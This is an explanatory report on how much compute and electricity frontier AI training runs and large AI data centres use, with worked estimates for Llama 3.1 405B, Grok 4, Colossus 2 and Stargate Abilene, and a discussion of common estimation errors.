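# Compute and power requirements of frontier AI training compared with deployment-oriented AI

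## Compute, power and energy, and the kinds of AI being compared

A modern artificial intelligence (AI) model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Developers make one by having computer chips process text, images or other data and correct the numbers when the model gets something wrong. The chips do arithmetic both to make the model and to run it each time someone uses it. Most of this happens in data centres, which house computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest data centres can now draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city.

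Some AI developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can do. Others want a chatbot that people will pay for, a better video feed, or a car that drives itself. People often claim that pursuing AGI takes far more computing power than AI for products or machines. Whether this is true may depend on how the claim is interpreted, and distinguishing the interpretations requires a few units and definitions.

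### Counting arithmetic

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines it slightly more broadly, as any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that training a recent top model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one such calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years.

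FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures speed, and differs from FLOP as miles per hour differs from miles. "Compute" is used more loosely, for either the arithmetic a task takes or the hardware that does it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines it both ways.

AI chips are built to do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells the most, under the name graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Their speeds differ, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, a GPU that first shipped in late 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database adds up the peak speeds of all the chips when they calculate with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that most frontier training uses, and divides the total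 by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the peak of one H100. Nvidia's data sheet lists double that figure, which assumes a shortcut called sparsity that most work cannot use.

H100-equivalents measure peak speed, but real workloads reach only part of that peak, a share engineers call utilisation. The unit also does not track electricity use, because chips differ in how much arithmetic they do per watt. On Epoch AI's list of AI data centres, the site with the most electrical capacity for computers, at 1,037 MW, has fewer H100-equivalents than two sites with less capacity. Counting chips by owner can also mislead, because AI companies rent much of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore separates compute used from compute owned.

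Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its count of AI chip sales excludes Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars, so a total based on that count misses computing power installed in vehicles.

### Power and energy

A watt (W) measures power, the rate at which something uses electricity. A watt-hour (Wh) measures energy, and is the amount used by drawing one watt for an hour. *Measuring electricity*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40 W bulb that burns for five hours and uses 200 Wh. Kilo means a thousand, and mega, giga and tera are each a thousand times the prefix before. A large power plant's output is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), and a country's yearly consumption in terawatt-hours (TWh).

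A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant draw of 1 GW amounts to 8,760 GWh, or 8.76 TWh, per year.

Mixing up kilowatts and kilowatt-hours is the most persistent confusion about the units, according to an explainer from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and it causes real problems in discussions of AI. A training run that draws 100 MW for 100 days uses 240 GWh, as does one that draws 400 MW for 25 days. At a flat price per unit, their electricity costs the same, but the second needs four times as much generating capacity. One therefore needs to know how long the machines ran to work out the bill from a figure in megawatts, or the strain on the grid from a figure in gigawatt-hours.

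"How much power" also depends on where one puts the meter. Epoch AI separates four layers, using the specifications of a recent Nvidia system:

| Layer | What it adds | Multiplier | If the chips draw 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | | | 100 MW |
| Servers | ordinary processors, memory, links between chips | 1.53 | 153 MW |
| All computing equipment | switches between servers, management machines | 1.14 | 174 MW |
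| Whole facility | cooling, lighting, losses in power supply | 1.4 | 244 MW |

The chips account for about 41% of the site's peak power draw. The third layer is IT power, the electrical capacity for all the computing hardware. The last multiplier is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead.

PUE varies considerably between data centres. Cooling alone takes about 7% of the electricity in efficient data centres run by the largest operators and over 30% in less efficient company-run ones, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI's database assumes a peak-load PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Operators usually publish an average over time, which tends to be lower because a yearly average includes cool days; Google's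 was 1.09 in 2025. Total facility power is typically 20–50% above IT power, so the phrase "a 1 GW data centre" is ambiguous unless the source specifies which of the two it means.

Data centres use less energy than their capacity would allow, because machines sit idle between jobs and some are always down for maintenance. Load factor, in the sense most useful for AI data centres, is the average power drawn divided by the power capacity, and Epoch AI puts it at typically 60–80%. A 1 GW site with a load factor of 70% uses about 6.1 TWh a year, compared with 8.76 TWh at full capacity. The assumed load factor can affect an estimate more than anything else does. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) gives 330 TWh for a set of proposed sites running at 50% of capacity and 530 TWh for the same sites at 80%.

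Electric utilities define load factor differently, as average demand divided by the highest demand that actually occurred. On that definition, *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) gives 80–90% for data centres and 30–40% for homes. The data-centre range may lean high, because a data-centre company, CloudHQ, funded the study, and steady demand is a selling point with utilities. The range need not contradict Epoch AI. A site that has 100 MW of capacity, never draws more than 80 MW and averages 68 MW has a load factor of 85% by the utilities' definition and 68% when measured against capacity. Load factor also depends on the kind of work. *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (Uptime Institute, 2026) describes training clusters as often running close to their peak power for long periods, and clusters that serve users as behaving more like ordinary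 computing.

### Training and use

Developers of general-purpose models use compute in stages. In pretraining, they train a model on billions or trillions of examples to give it broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting base model is not yet very useful.

Developers then adjust the model in post-training. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. It judges them by what people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, by whether the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and use a little, because the model has to generate answers as part of its training.

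Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as when a chatbot plans a trip or a car's software interprets a camera image. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more compute per question to produce better answers.

A final training run is the training that produces the released model. It follows experiments, abandoned approaches and unreleased models, which Ostrovsky reports take many times as much compute as the final run. Research compute means the compute used for all of this work, including the final run.

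### AGI and frontier models

AGI has no agreed measure. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, one of their co-authors at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001. The 2026 paper proposes dividing human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing an AI on each with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses ten domains, and sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

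Both definitions describe what a system can do, and neither mentions compute. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave open how the system does it. So nobody can look up how much compute AGI needs, but one can estimate how much goes into models whose developers are aiming at AGI. In practice, those are mostly frontier models.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, usually among those trained with the most compute. Lawmakers tend to prefer a fixed threshold, which is easier to enforce. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Recent frontier runs are already about that size, so if runs keep growing, a model could comfortably exceed the threshold and still be far from the frontier.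 The legislature seems to have expected this, since the law requires the state's Department of Technology to reassess the definition by January 2027 and every year after that.

### AI built for use

Deployment-oriented AI is AI that a company develops mainly for particular products, industries or machines. It comes in three broad kinds.

Language-model products include chatbots, coding assistants and agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. A product can include several models as well as other software. ChatGPT, for example, combines models, which have included GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other features.

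Specialised systems do one job or a narrow range of jobs. Recommenders pick the next video or advertisement; other systems forecast the weather, sort photographs or subtitle films.

Embodied AI, which the industry also calls physical AI, controls a machine such as a robot or a vehicle. Response time matters more for these systems than for a chatbot, because a car that recognises a hazard correctly but too late has still failed.

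These categories overlap substantially. A developer may see a frontier model as a step towards AGI and, on the day of its release, use it to run a chatbot with a billion users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics among its examples of general-purpose AI, and Burnell and colleagues include motor movements among the outputs that a general intelligence should be able to produce. Some people also regard robots as a route to AGI. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), in *Embodied AI*, think that leadership in embodied AI could in theory put China ahead in the race for AGI. *China's Embodied AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is partly about Chinese scientists who hope that a body will remedy the limits of large models. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions embodied AI and the search for paths to AGI in a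 single sentence, reproduced in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

### The claim and its four readings

This report tests the claim that training aimed at AGI needs far more compute, and therefore far more power, than AI built for products or machines. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China is running multiple AI races* summarises a similar view from the China analyst Kyle Chan. He describes several AI races, contrasting the pursuit of AGI with Chinese firms' competition on efficiency, adoption and physical integration instead of raw computing power.

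This example shows how easily a comparison between kinds of AI can become a comparison between more and less efficient ways of building general-purpose AI. The summary's evidence of efficiency includes DeepSeek's V3.2, which nearly matches leading American models on complex reasoning but is itself a general-purpose model. Its efficiency doesn't show whether a recommender or a robot needs fewer resources.

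There are at least four things that the claim could mean:

| Comparison | What stands on each side | Usual units |
|---|---|---|
| One training run against another | The final run of a frontier model; the final run of, say, a driving model | FLOP, GWh |
| One development programme against another | All research compute, with experiments and unreleased models | FLOP, or H100-equivalents in use over a year |
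| One unit of service against another | A chatbot's answer; an hour of a robot's work | FLOP, Wh |
| Total use once deployed | Every answer to every user; every vehicle in a fleet | Average GW, TWh a year |

The answers can differ by many orders of magnitude. Ostrovsky puts a typical chatbot response at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP, a trillionth of a frontier training run. But if a billion people each asked for ten such responses a day, they would use as much compute as the whole training run in 100 days. A small figure per vehicle could add up in the same way across a fleet. A comparison can also easily mix rows by accident, for instance by setting a frontier laboratory's entire research programme beside the chip in one robot, and it will then favour the claim whether or not the claim is true.

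The categories also overlap, which creates a problem that changing units cannot fix. Suppose a company fine-tunes an existing general-purpose model to control a robot. The fine-tuning may take little compute, even though the original training run took an enormous amount. California's rule for counting compute adds the original run to the later modifications, so the robot's model would appear to have required a great deal of compute. An engineer asking how much compute it took to get from the existing model to a working robot would count only the fine-tuning. Both totals are correct, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether training embodied AI takes much compute.

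## How the electricity used by a training run is calculated

The electricity used by a training run is usually estimated, because developers rarely publish the figure. Analysts work out how much arithmetic the run took, how long the chips ran, and how much power the chips and everything around them drew. When a developer publishes the main inputs, the estimate is probably within about 25% of the true figure. For most recent frontier models, it could easily be off by a factor of two. These estimates cover only the final training run, not the experiments that come before it.

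### Estimating compute

The first method starts from the model. A language model reads text in tokens, short pieces that average about four characters of English in Meta's Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical paper. For each token, every parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

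compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper about multilingual training data, uses the rule to compare open models. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, so the run took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates the tokens in a passage to one another. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the passage's length, so the omission matters more for long passages. For a passage of 8,192 tokens, the rule gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family. Nvidia's benchmark figure for the same model is 2.17 × 10¹⁶, or 9% more, which is a small difference by the standards of this subject.

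The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Large clusters also break down often. Over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, and a single failed GPU could force the whole job to restart. OpenAI's GPT-3 reached only about 20% of its chips' peak in 2020, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). Large runs now typically reach 30–40%, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute.

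If a developer publishes enough to use both methods, each is a check on the other.

### From chips to electricity

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Patterson and colleagues calculate energy with what is essentially this formula:

energy = chip-hours × average power per chip, including its share of the server × PUE

Dividing the energy by the length of the run gives the average power.

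The power per chip is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 W, but a common server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. In a large cluster, network switches and other equipment raise this to around 1,500 W, according to EPRI's figures. These are maximums, and Epoch AI estimates that the average during training is about three-quarters of the peak.

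Overhead estimates based on hardware specifications may be too high. OpenAI measured the power used to train GPT-3 at 330 W per GPU, including the server, for chips rated at 300 W. Those machines were older, so the ratio may not apply to the H100, and few developers have published measurements that would show whether it does.

A chip's power draw does not fall in proportion to its utilisation (the share of its peak speed at which it runs), because chips draw a lot of power even while they wait for data. A run can have a utilisation of 35% and still draw 75% of its peak power, so multiplying by utilisation as well would underestimate the electricity used. Low utilisation increases electricity use because the chips have to run for longer to do the same arithmetic.

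### A run with published inputs: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model is now far behind the frontier, but it is still useful for checking the method because Meta published most of the information needed.

The model has 405 billion parameters. According to the blogger aniketmi's summary of the technical paper, Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb then gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with the paper's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

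Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers the whole family, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, the format Meta mainly used, so the chips could have done 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. They actually did 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a utilisation of 34.5%.

Meta reports a higher figure, 38–43%, but it seems to describe only the time when training was running properly. The run made useful progress for a little over 90% of the elapsed time, and multiplying Meta's 41% for its main set-up by 90% gives 37%. Adding the 9% for attention raises the 34.5% figure to about 38%. With these adjustments, the two methods agree to within about one percentage point.

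The next table extends the calculation to the whole facility, with the multipliers that Epoch AI used for a later model trained on H100s.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, at rated power | 30.84 million hours × 700 W | 21.6 GWh |
| Add servers and network | × 2.03 | 43.8 GWh |
| Add cooling and power losses | × 1.2 (PUE) | 52.6 GWh |
| Adjust from peak to average draw | × 0.75 | 39 GWh |
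| Average power over 90 days | ÷ 2,160 hours | 18 MW |

Other reasonable inputs change the total only moderately. With 1,275 W per chip, a PUE of 1.1 and an average draw of 70% of peak, the estimate is 30 GWh. With 1,500 W per chip, a PUE of 1.3 and an average draw of 75%, it is 45 GWh.

The 90-day duration is EPRI's figure. The training run would have taken 78 days with all 16,384 GPUs running throughout, so Meta presumably used fewer for part of the time. The cluster's peak demand at full size was probably about 28 MW. Meta's paper describes sudden swings "on the order of tens of megawatts" when all the GPUs paused or restarted together. If both figures are right, most of the load could drop off or return at once, which is much harder for a grid to handle than a steady 18 MW.

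Multiplying the model card's "training power consumption" of 700 W by the chip-hours gives 22 GWh, little more than half of the likely total. Meta's own emissions estimate appears to use the same method. The card gives 8,930 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, which works out at 0.41 kg per kWh if the run used 21.6 GWh, close to the US grid average of 0.43 kg that Patterson and colleagues used for 2020. If the run used 39 GWh, the figure would be only 0.23 kg. Counting only the chips would also be consistent with Meta's earlier practice. Its calculation for Llama 2 left out the rest of the server, the links between chips and the cooling, according to a passage reproduced in the online discussion *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*.

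### A run with estimated inputs: Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 310 GWh, about eight times as much as training Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI started with 246 million H100-hours and applied the multipliers from the table above.

The arithmetic is the same as for Llama, but xAI did not publish the chip-hours. Epoch AI inferred them from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that its figures for both chip-hours and FLOP are based largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague".

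Grok 4 probably took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B, but only an estimated eight times the energy, which is odd because both used the same type of chip. Doing that much arithmetic in 246 million chip-hours would have required 57% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, far above the usual range. With 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, 29% would have been enough. Either xAI did much of the training in 8-bit, or at least one of the two estimates is off.

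One can also start from the FLOP and work towards the energy, with the same power per chip:

| Number format | Utilisation | H100-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 40% | 175 million | 220 GWh |
| 8-bit | 30% | 234 million | 300 GWh |
| 16-bit | 40% | 351 million | 450 GWh |
| 16-bit | 30% | 468 million | 600 GWh |

The highest figure is 2.7 times the lowest, and the table treats the FLOP count as known, although it is also an estimate. For Llama, the highest figure was 1.5 times the lowest.

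The evidence on Grok 3 doesn't narrow the range much. EPRI reports that xAI trained it on about 100,000 H100s, perhaps for around 120 days. That would be 288 million chip-hours, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, supposedly the bigger run. xAI may have used only part of the cluster for some of that time, or the estimate for Grok 4 may be too low.

The average power is even less certain than the energy. xAI doubled its Memphis data centre from 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs in 2025, and EPRI notes that it is unclear how many were online when Grok 4 trained. Completing 246 million chip-hours would take 103 days at an average of about 130 MW with 100,000 GPUs, or 51 days at about 260 MW with 200,000.

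Published emissions figures for Grok 4 also differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI gives 154,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, while a Stanford report gives 72,816, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*. Different assumptions about which equipment to count and how its electricity was generated could explain the gap. Epoch AI counts the whole facility and assumes that it ran on natural gas. Counting only the chips at their rated power, and applying the average US grid emissions from Patterson and colleagues, would give about 74,000 tonnes, though Stanford may have used a different method.

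Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest training run, although it is still the usual example. Ostrovsky used it to illustrate training energy in July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of the group's work up to late November 2026, includes no energy estimate for a larger run. It reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers could therefore have done a considerably larger run, but they have published less about any such run.

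### How fast the power for training has grown

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year, but the power they draw has grown by a factor of only about 2.2, according to Epoch AI's August 2025 summary of its work with EPRI. By then the largest runs drew more than 100 MW. Both power figures refer to the peak demand of the whole facility, so they are not directly comparable with the 18 MW average for Llama.

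Power has grown more slowly than compute because chips have become more efficient and because developers have let runs go on for longer. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, so each FLOP takes less electricity. Meanwhile runs have lengthened by 26–50% a year, which spreads the work over more days. EPRI combines the factors like this:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

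If compute grows fourfold a year, run length by 26% and efficiency by 40%, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.40) = 2.27 a year. Over three years, compute would grow 64-fold and power about 12-fold.

Longer runs reduce the power needed but not the energy. Growth in energy is therefore growth in compute divided by growth in efficiency alone, or 4 ÷ 1.40, which is about 2.9. The electricity used per run has been growing faster than the power, so growth in megawatts understates how quickly consumption is rising.

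The formula's close match with the observed trend is partly luck. The 26% annual growth in run length comes from a broad set of notable models since 2010, whereas frontier runs have lengthened by about 50% a year since 2018. Using 50% implies that power grows by a factor of 1.9 a year. EPRI's direct estimates from hardware are 2.2 for frontier models and 1.95 for large AI supercomputers. The data don't support an estimate much more precise than roughly doubling every year.

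Individual models fit the pattern reasonably well. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW, and about two years later xAI trained Grok 3 at around 150 MW. Compute grew about 20-fold, power about sevenfold and run length by perhaps a quarter, which implies that efficiency improved by a factor of 2.3, or a little over 50% a year. Comparing GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B gives a similar result over a longer period. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP and 1.287 GWh. By the estimate above, Llama's training in 2024 did about four times as much arithmetic per unit of electricity as GPT-3's, an improvement of 41% a year. Some of this improvement came from higher utilisation rather than better chips.

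A change in one factor may not have a predictable effect on the others. If chips become more efficient, developers may train larger models instead of using less power. If they decide runs can't get any longer, they may build bigger clusters or accept slower growth in compute. EPRI acknowledges this problem, which particularly affects its projections to 2030.

### Why estimates go wrong

The biggest problem is missing information. When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, analysts sometimes estimate its training compute from its test scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method was fairly accurate for Llama 3.1 405B, giving 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵, but its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four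 times the true figure.

Estimates of training compute can vary widely even within one organisation. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but labels the figure as imprecise. A white paper Epoch AI prepared for EPRI suggests around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on OpenAI's remark that the model used a "new order of magnitude of compute". The second figure is about three times the first, so electricity estimates based on them would differ by the same factor.

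A simpler error is to use a chip's peak speed for the wrong number format. If an analyst estimates compute from chip-hours and an assumed 40% utilisation, using the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run, or the reverse, makes the result wrong by a factor of two. Neither peak is right for a run that mixes the two formats, as DeepSeek's training of V3 did.

The rule of thumb also needs care with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, the parameter count has to be the number active per token, as *ÜberWeb* specifies, and not the much larger total. Google's translation model GShard-600B has 619 billion parameters but activates only 0.25% of them for each token, so using the total would overstate its compute 400-fold. By Patterson and colleagues' figures, its training used 24 MWh, while GPT-3, which has fewer than a third as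 many parameters but uses all of them for every token, took 1,287 MWh. A model's total size is therefore a poor guide to its electricity use, although this comparison isn't a fair test of which design is better, because GShard only translates.

Reinforcement learning may now be the hardest part to estimate. In pretraining, the chips process many tokens of existing text at once. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the parameters from memory again for each new token. They spend more time waiting, so utilisation is lower. The rule of thumb also fails, because writing a token takes only about two FLOP per parameter and the developer may discard many answers without training on them.

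Developers rarely publish utilisation for reinforcement learning, but a hypothetical example shows how low utilisation affects electricity use. If half of a run's FLOP went to pretraining at 40% utilisation and half to reinforcement learning at 20%, the run would need 50% more chip-hours than if all of it had reached 40%. Electricity use would rise by somewhat less, because chips draw a little less power while waiting. As reinforcement learning takes up more of training, an estimate that applies one utilisation figure to the whole run is increasingly likely to be too low.

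### The 2019 estimate that was 88 times too high

The best-known mistake in this field is an estimate that Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum published in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They wanted to make researchers aware of the financial cost and emissions of language models, and most of their examples were modest. Training a full-size translation model, Transformer (big), took about 200 kWh. The mistaken estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which Google researchers had automatically tried out many model designs to find a better one, the Evolved Transformer. Strubell and her colleagues estimated that the search used 656,000 kWh and emitted 284 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, more than four times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel.

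Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google and had access to the original records, found that the search had used 7,500 kWh and emitted 3.2 tonnes, so the 2019 estimate of its emissions was 88 times too high.

Strubell and colleagues overestimated the energy mainly because they assumed full-size training throughout the search. To save time, the Google researchers had tested designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best ones, but their paper did not make this obvious. This assumption alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. The remaining factor of nearly five arose because Strubell and colleagues assumed ordinary GPUs in an average data centre, when Google had used its own, more efficient chips and facilities.

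Strubell and colleagues came close to the right answer. Their results also list the search as 32,623 hours on Google's TPUs, nearly the same as the 32,640 chip-hours (200 chips for 6.8 days) that Patterson and colleagues report. But Google hadn't published the chips' power draw, so the 2019 paper gave no energy figure for the TPU row. It gave one only for GPUs, using the 84 hours that the full-size model needed. With the 208 W per chip that Google later disclosed and a PUE of 1.10, the TPU row would have given 7,500 kWh.

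Press reports then added to the confusion by presenting the emissions from the search as the emissions from training one model. Developers don't repeat such a search every time they train a model. Google reused the Evolved Transformer, the design found by the search, in a chatbot called Meena. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the design's greater efficiency saved about 15 times the search's emissions in that project alone.

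## How much power the largest AI data centres can draw

The largest AI data centre today is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Its IT power is about 1,250 MW, so with cooling and other overhead it could draw 1.5–1.7 GW when everything is running at once. Its average use is lower, and several companies share the site. For comparison, training Grok 4 in 2025 probably took an average of 130–260 MW.

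### How outsiders measure a site

Operators publish little about individual sites, but large data centres are hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or around the building. Epoch AI looks for this equipment in satellite images, along with rows of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory rarely has all three. The search is harder in China, where a building often covers the substation.

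Analysts then count the cooling units and their fans, measure the fans, and estimate cooling capacity using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, they saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit corresponds to 212 MW. In other checks, the model's estimates were 77–118% of the comparison figures. Those checks probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI had adjusted it to fit the same data.

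Diesel backup generators pollute, so US developers normally need an air-quality permit for them, and the application shows the number and size of the generators they plan. These figures help estimate a site's peak demand, which is often close to its backup capacity. This method is becoming less reliable because many of the largest sites install much less backup than they would need to run at full power.

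The best evidence of how much power a data centre can draw is a count of its chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each one's share of server power, and then by 1.14 to account for network switches and other equipment. SpaceX disclosed the server power needed for this calculation in its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public: 210 MW for the first cluster at Colossus 2, 220 MW for the second and over 400 MW for the next expansion. The total of 830 MW, times 1.14, gives 946 MW of IT power. As a check, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and 900 MW from the gas turbines that supply the site.

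The method can go badly wrong when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling, so at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon houses chips for Anthropic, analysts have to rely on other signs, such as finished roofs and generators. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running there. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, that was consistent with the seven buildings it already believed were in operation.

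### A worked example: Stargate Abilene

The first site in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres, is in Abilene, Texas, and has eight buildings. Crusoe, the developer, put the IT power at 103 MW per building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes that the first building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. SpaceX's filing implies that each chip needs about 1.91 kW of server power, so 50,000 would need about 96 MW, which is roughly consistent with Crusoe's figure.

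| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power of one building | Crusoe's figure | 103 MW |
| Check against chips | 50,000 × 1.91 kW × 1.14 | 109 MW |
| IT power of the site | 8 × 103 MW | 824 MW |
| Total facility power, peak PUE of 1.4 | 824 MW × 1.4 | 1,154 MW |
| The same, peak PUE of 1.2 | 824 MW × 1.2 | 989 MW |

Of the two values, Epoch AI uses 1.4 by default here. Its six separate estimates of total power per building range from 139 to 190 MW, and it chose 147 MW, or 1,176 MW for the site. Whether Abilene counts as a gigawatt data centre therefore depends on whether one includes the overhead, and slightly on the assumed cooling efficiency.

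It also depends on the last two of the eight buildings. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six, totalling 618 MW, had been handed over to the customer. He gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimates that they started up around 1 November, based on how finished they looked in March and how long an earlier building took to start up from a similar stage.

Using the multipliers from the first section, the AI chips would take about 470 MW of the 1,154 MW, and the rest of the computing equipment about 350 MW. That leaves about 330 MW for cooling, lighting and power supply losses. This last figure is the hardest to estimate because air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two, according to Epoch AI.

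### The largest sites

The top five after Epoch AI's update of late November 2026 are:

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
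| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. That order was uncertain. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle. Its estimate for Colossus 2 falls well within that range.

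Epoch AI's list could also be missing a large site. Epoch AI estimates that the list covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30–79%. Most of the missing data centres are probably small, because it has searched hardest for the biggest ones, but it knows much less about sites outside the United States. Before the November update, the largest of those on the list was DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, at 473 MW.

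Few other public estimates are available to compare with these. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis has its own satellite-based model but sells access to it. Many news stories about the size of AI data centres draw on Epoch AI, so agreement among them is often not independent confirmation.

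### Why compute grows faster than power

In August 2024, Google's data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record for IT power at one site, at 237 MW. Epoch AI found that the record has since doubled about every ten months, which is a factor of 2.3 per year. Its parallel analysis of computing capacity shows a doubling every seven months, or a factor of 3.3 per year.

Compute at the record-holding sites has grown faster than power, mostly because chips have improved. Compute has grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so compute per megawatt has grown by about 43% a year, close to the 40% improvement in chip efficiency that EPRI uses. In early 2025 Colossus 1, xAI's older Memphis site, had around 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Abilene has 1,240. The match with EPRI is weaker evidence than it seems, because part of the 43% comes from Epoch AI's assumptions. For most sites, Epoch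 AI estimates compute from power, using the efficiency of the chips it thinks the owner was buying.

The compute a data centre gets from each megawatt also depends on which chips its owner chooses. New Carlisle gets less because it runs on Amazon's Trainium2, which is less efficient than Nvidia's recent chips.

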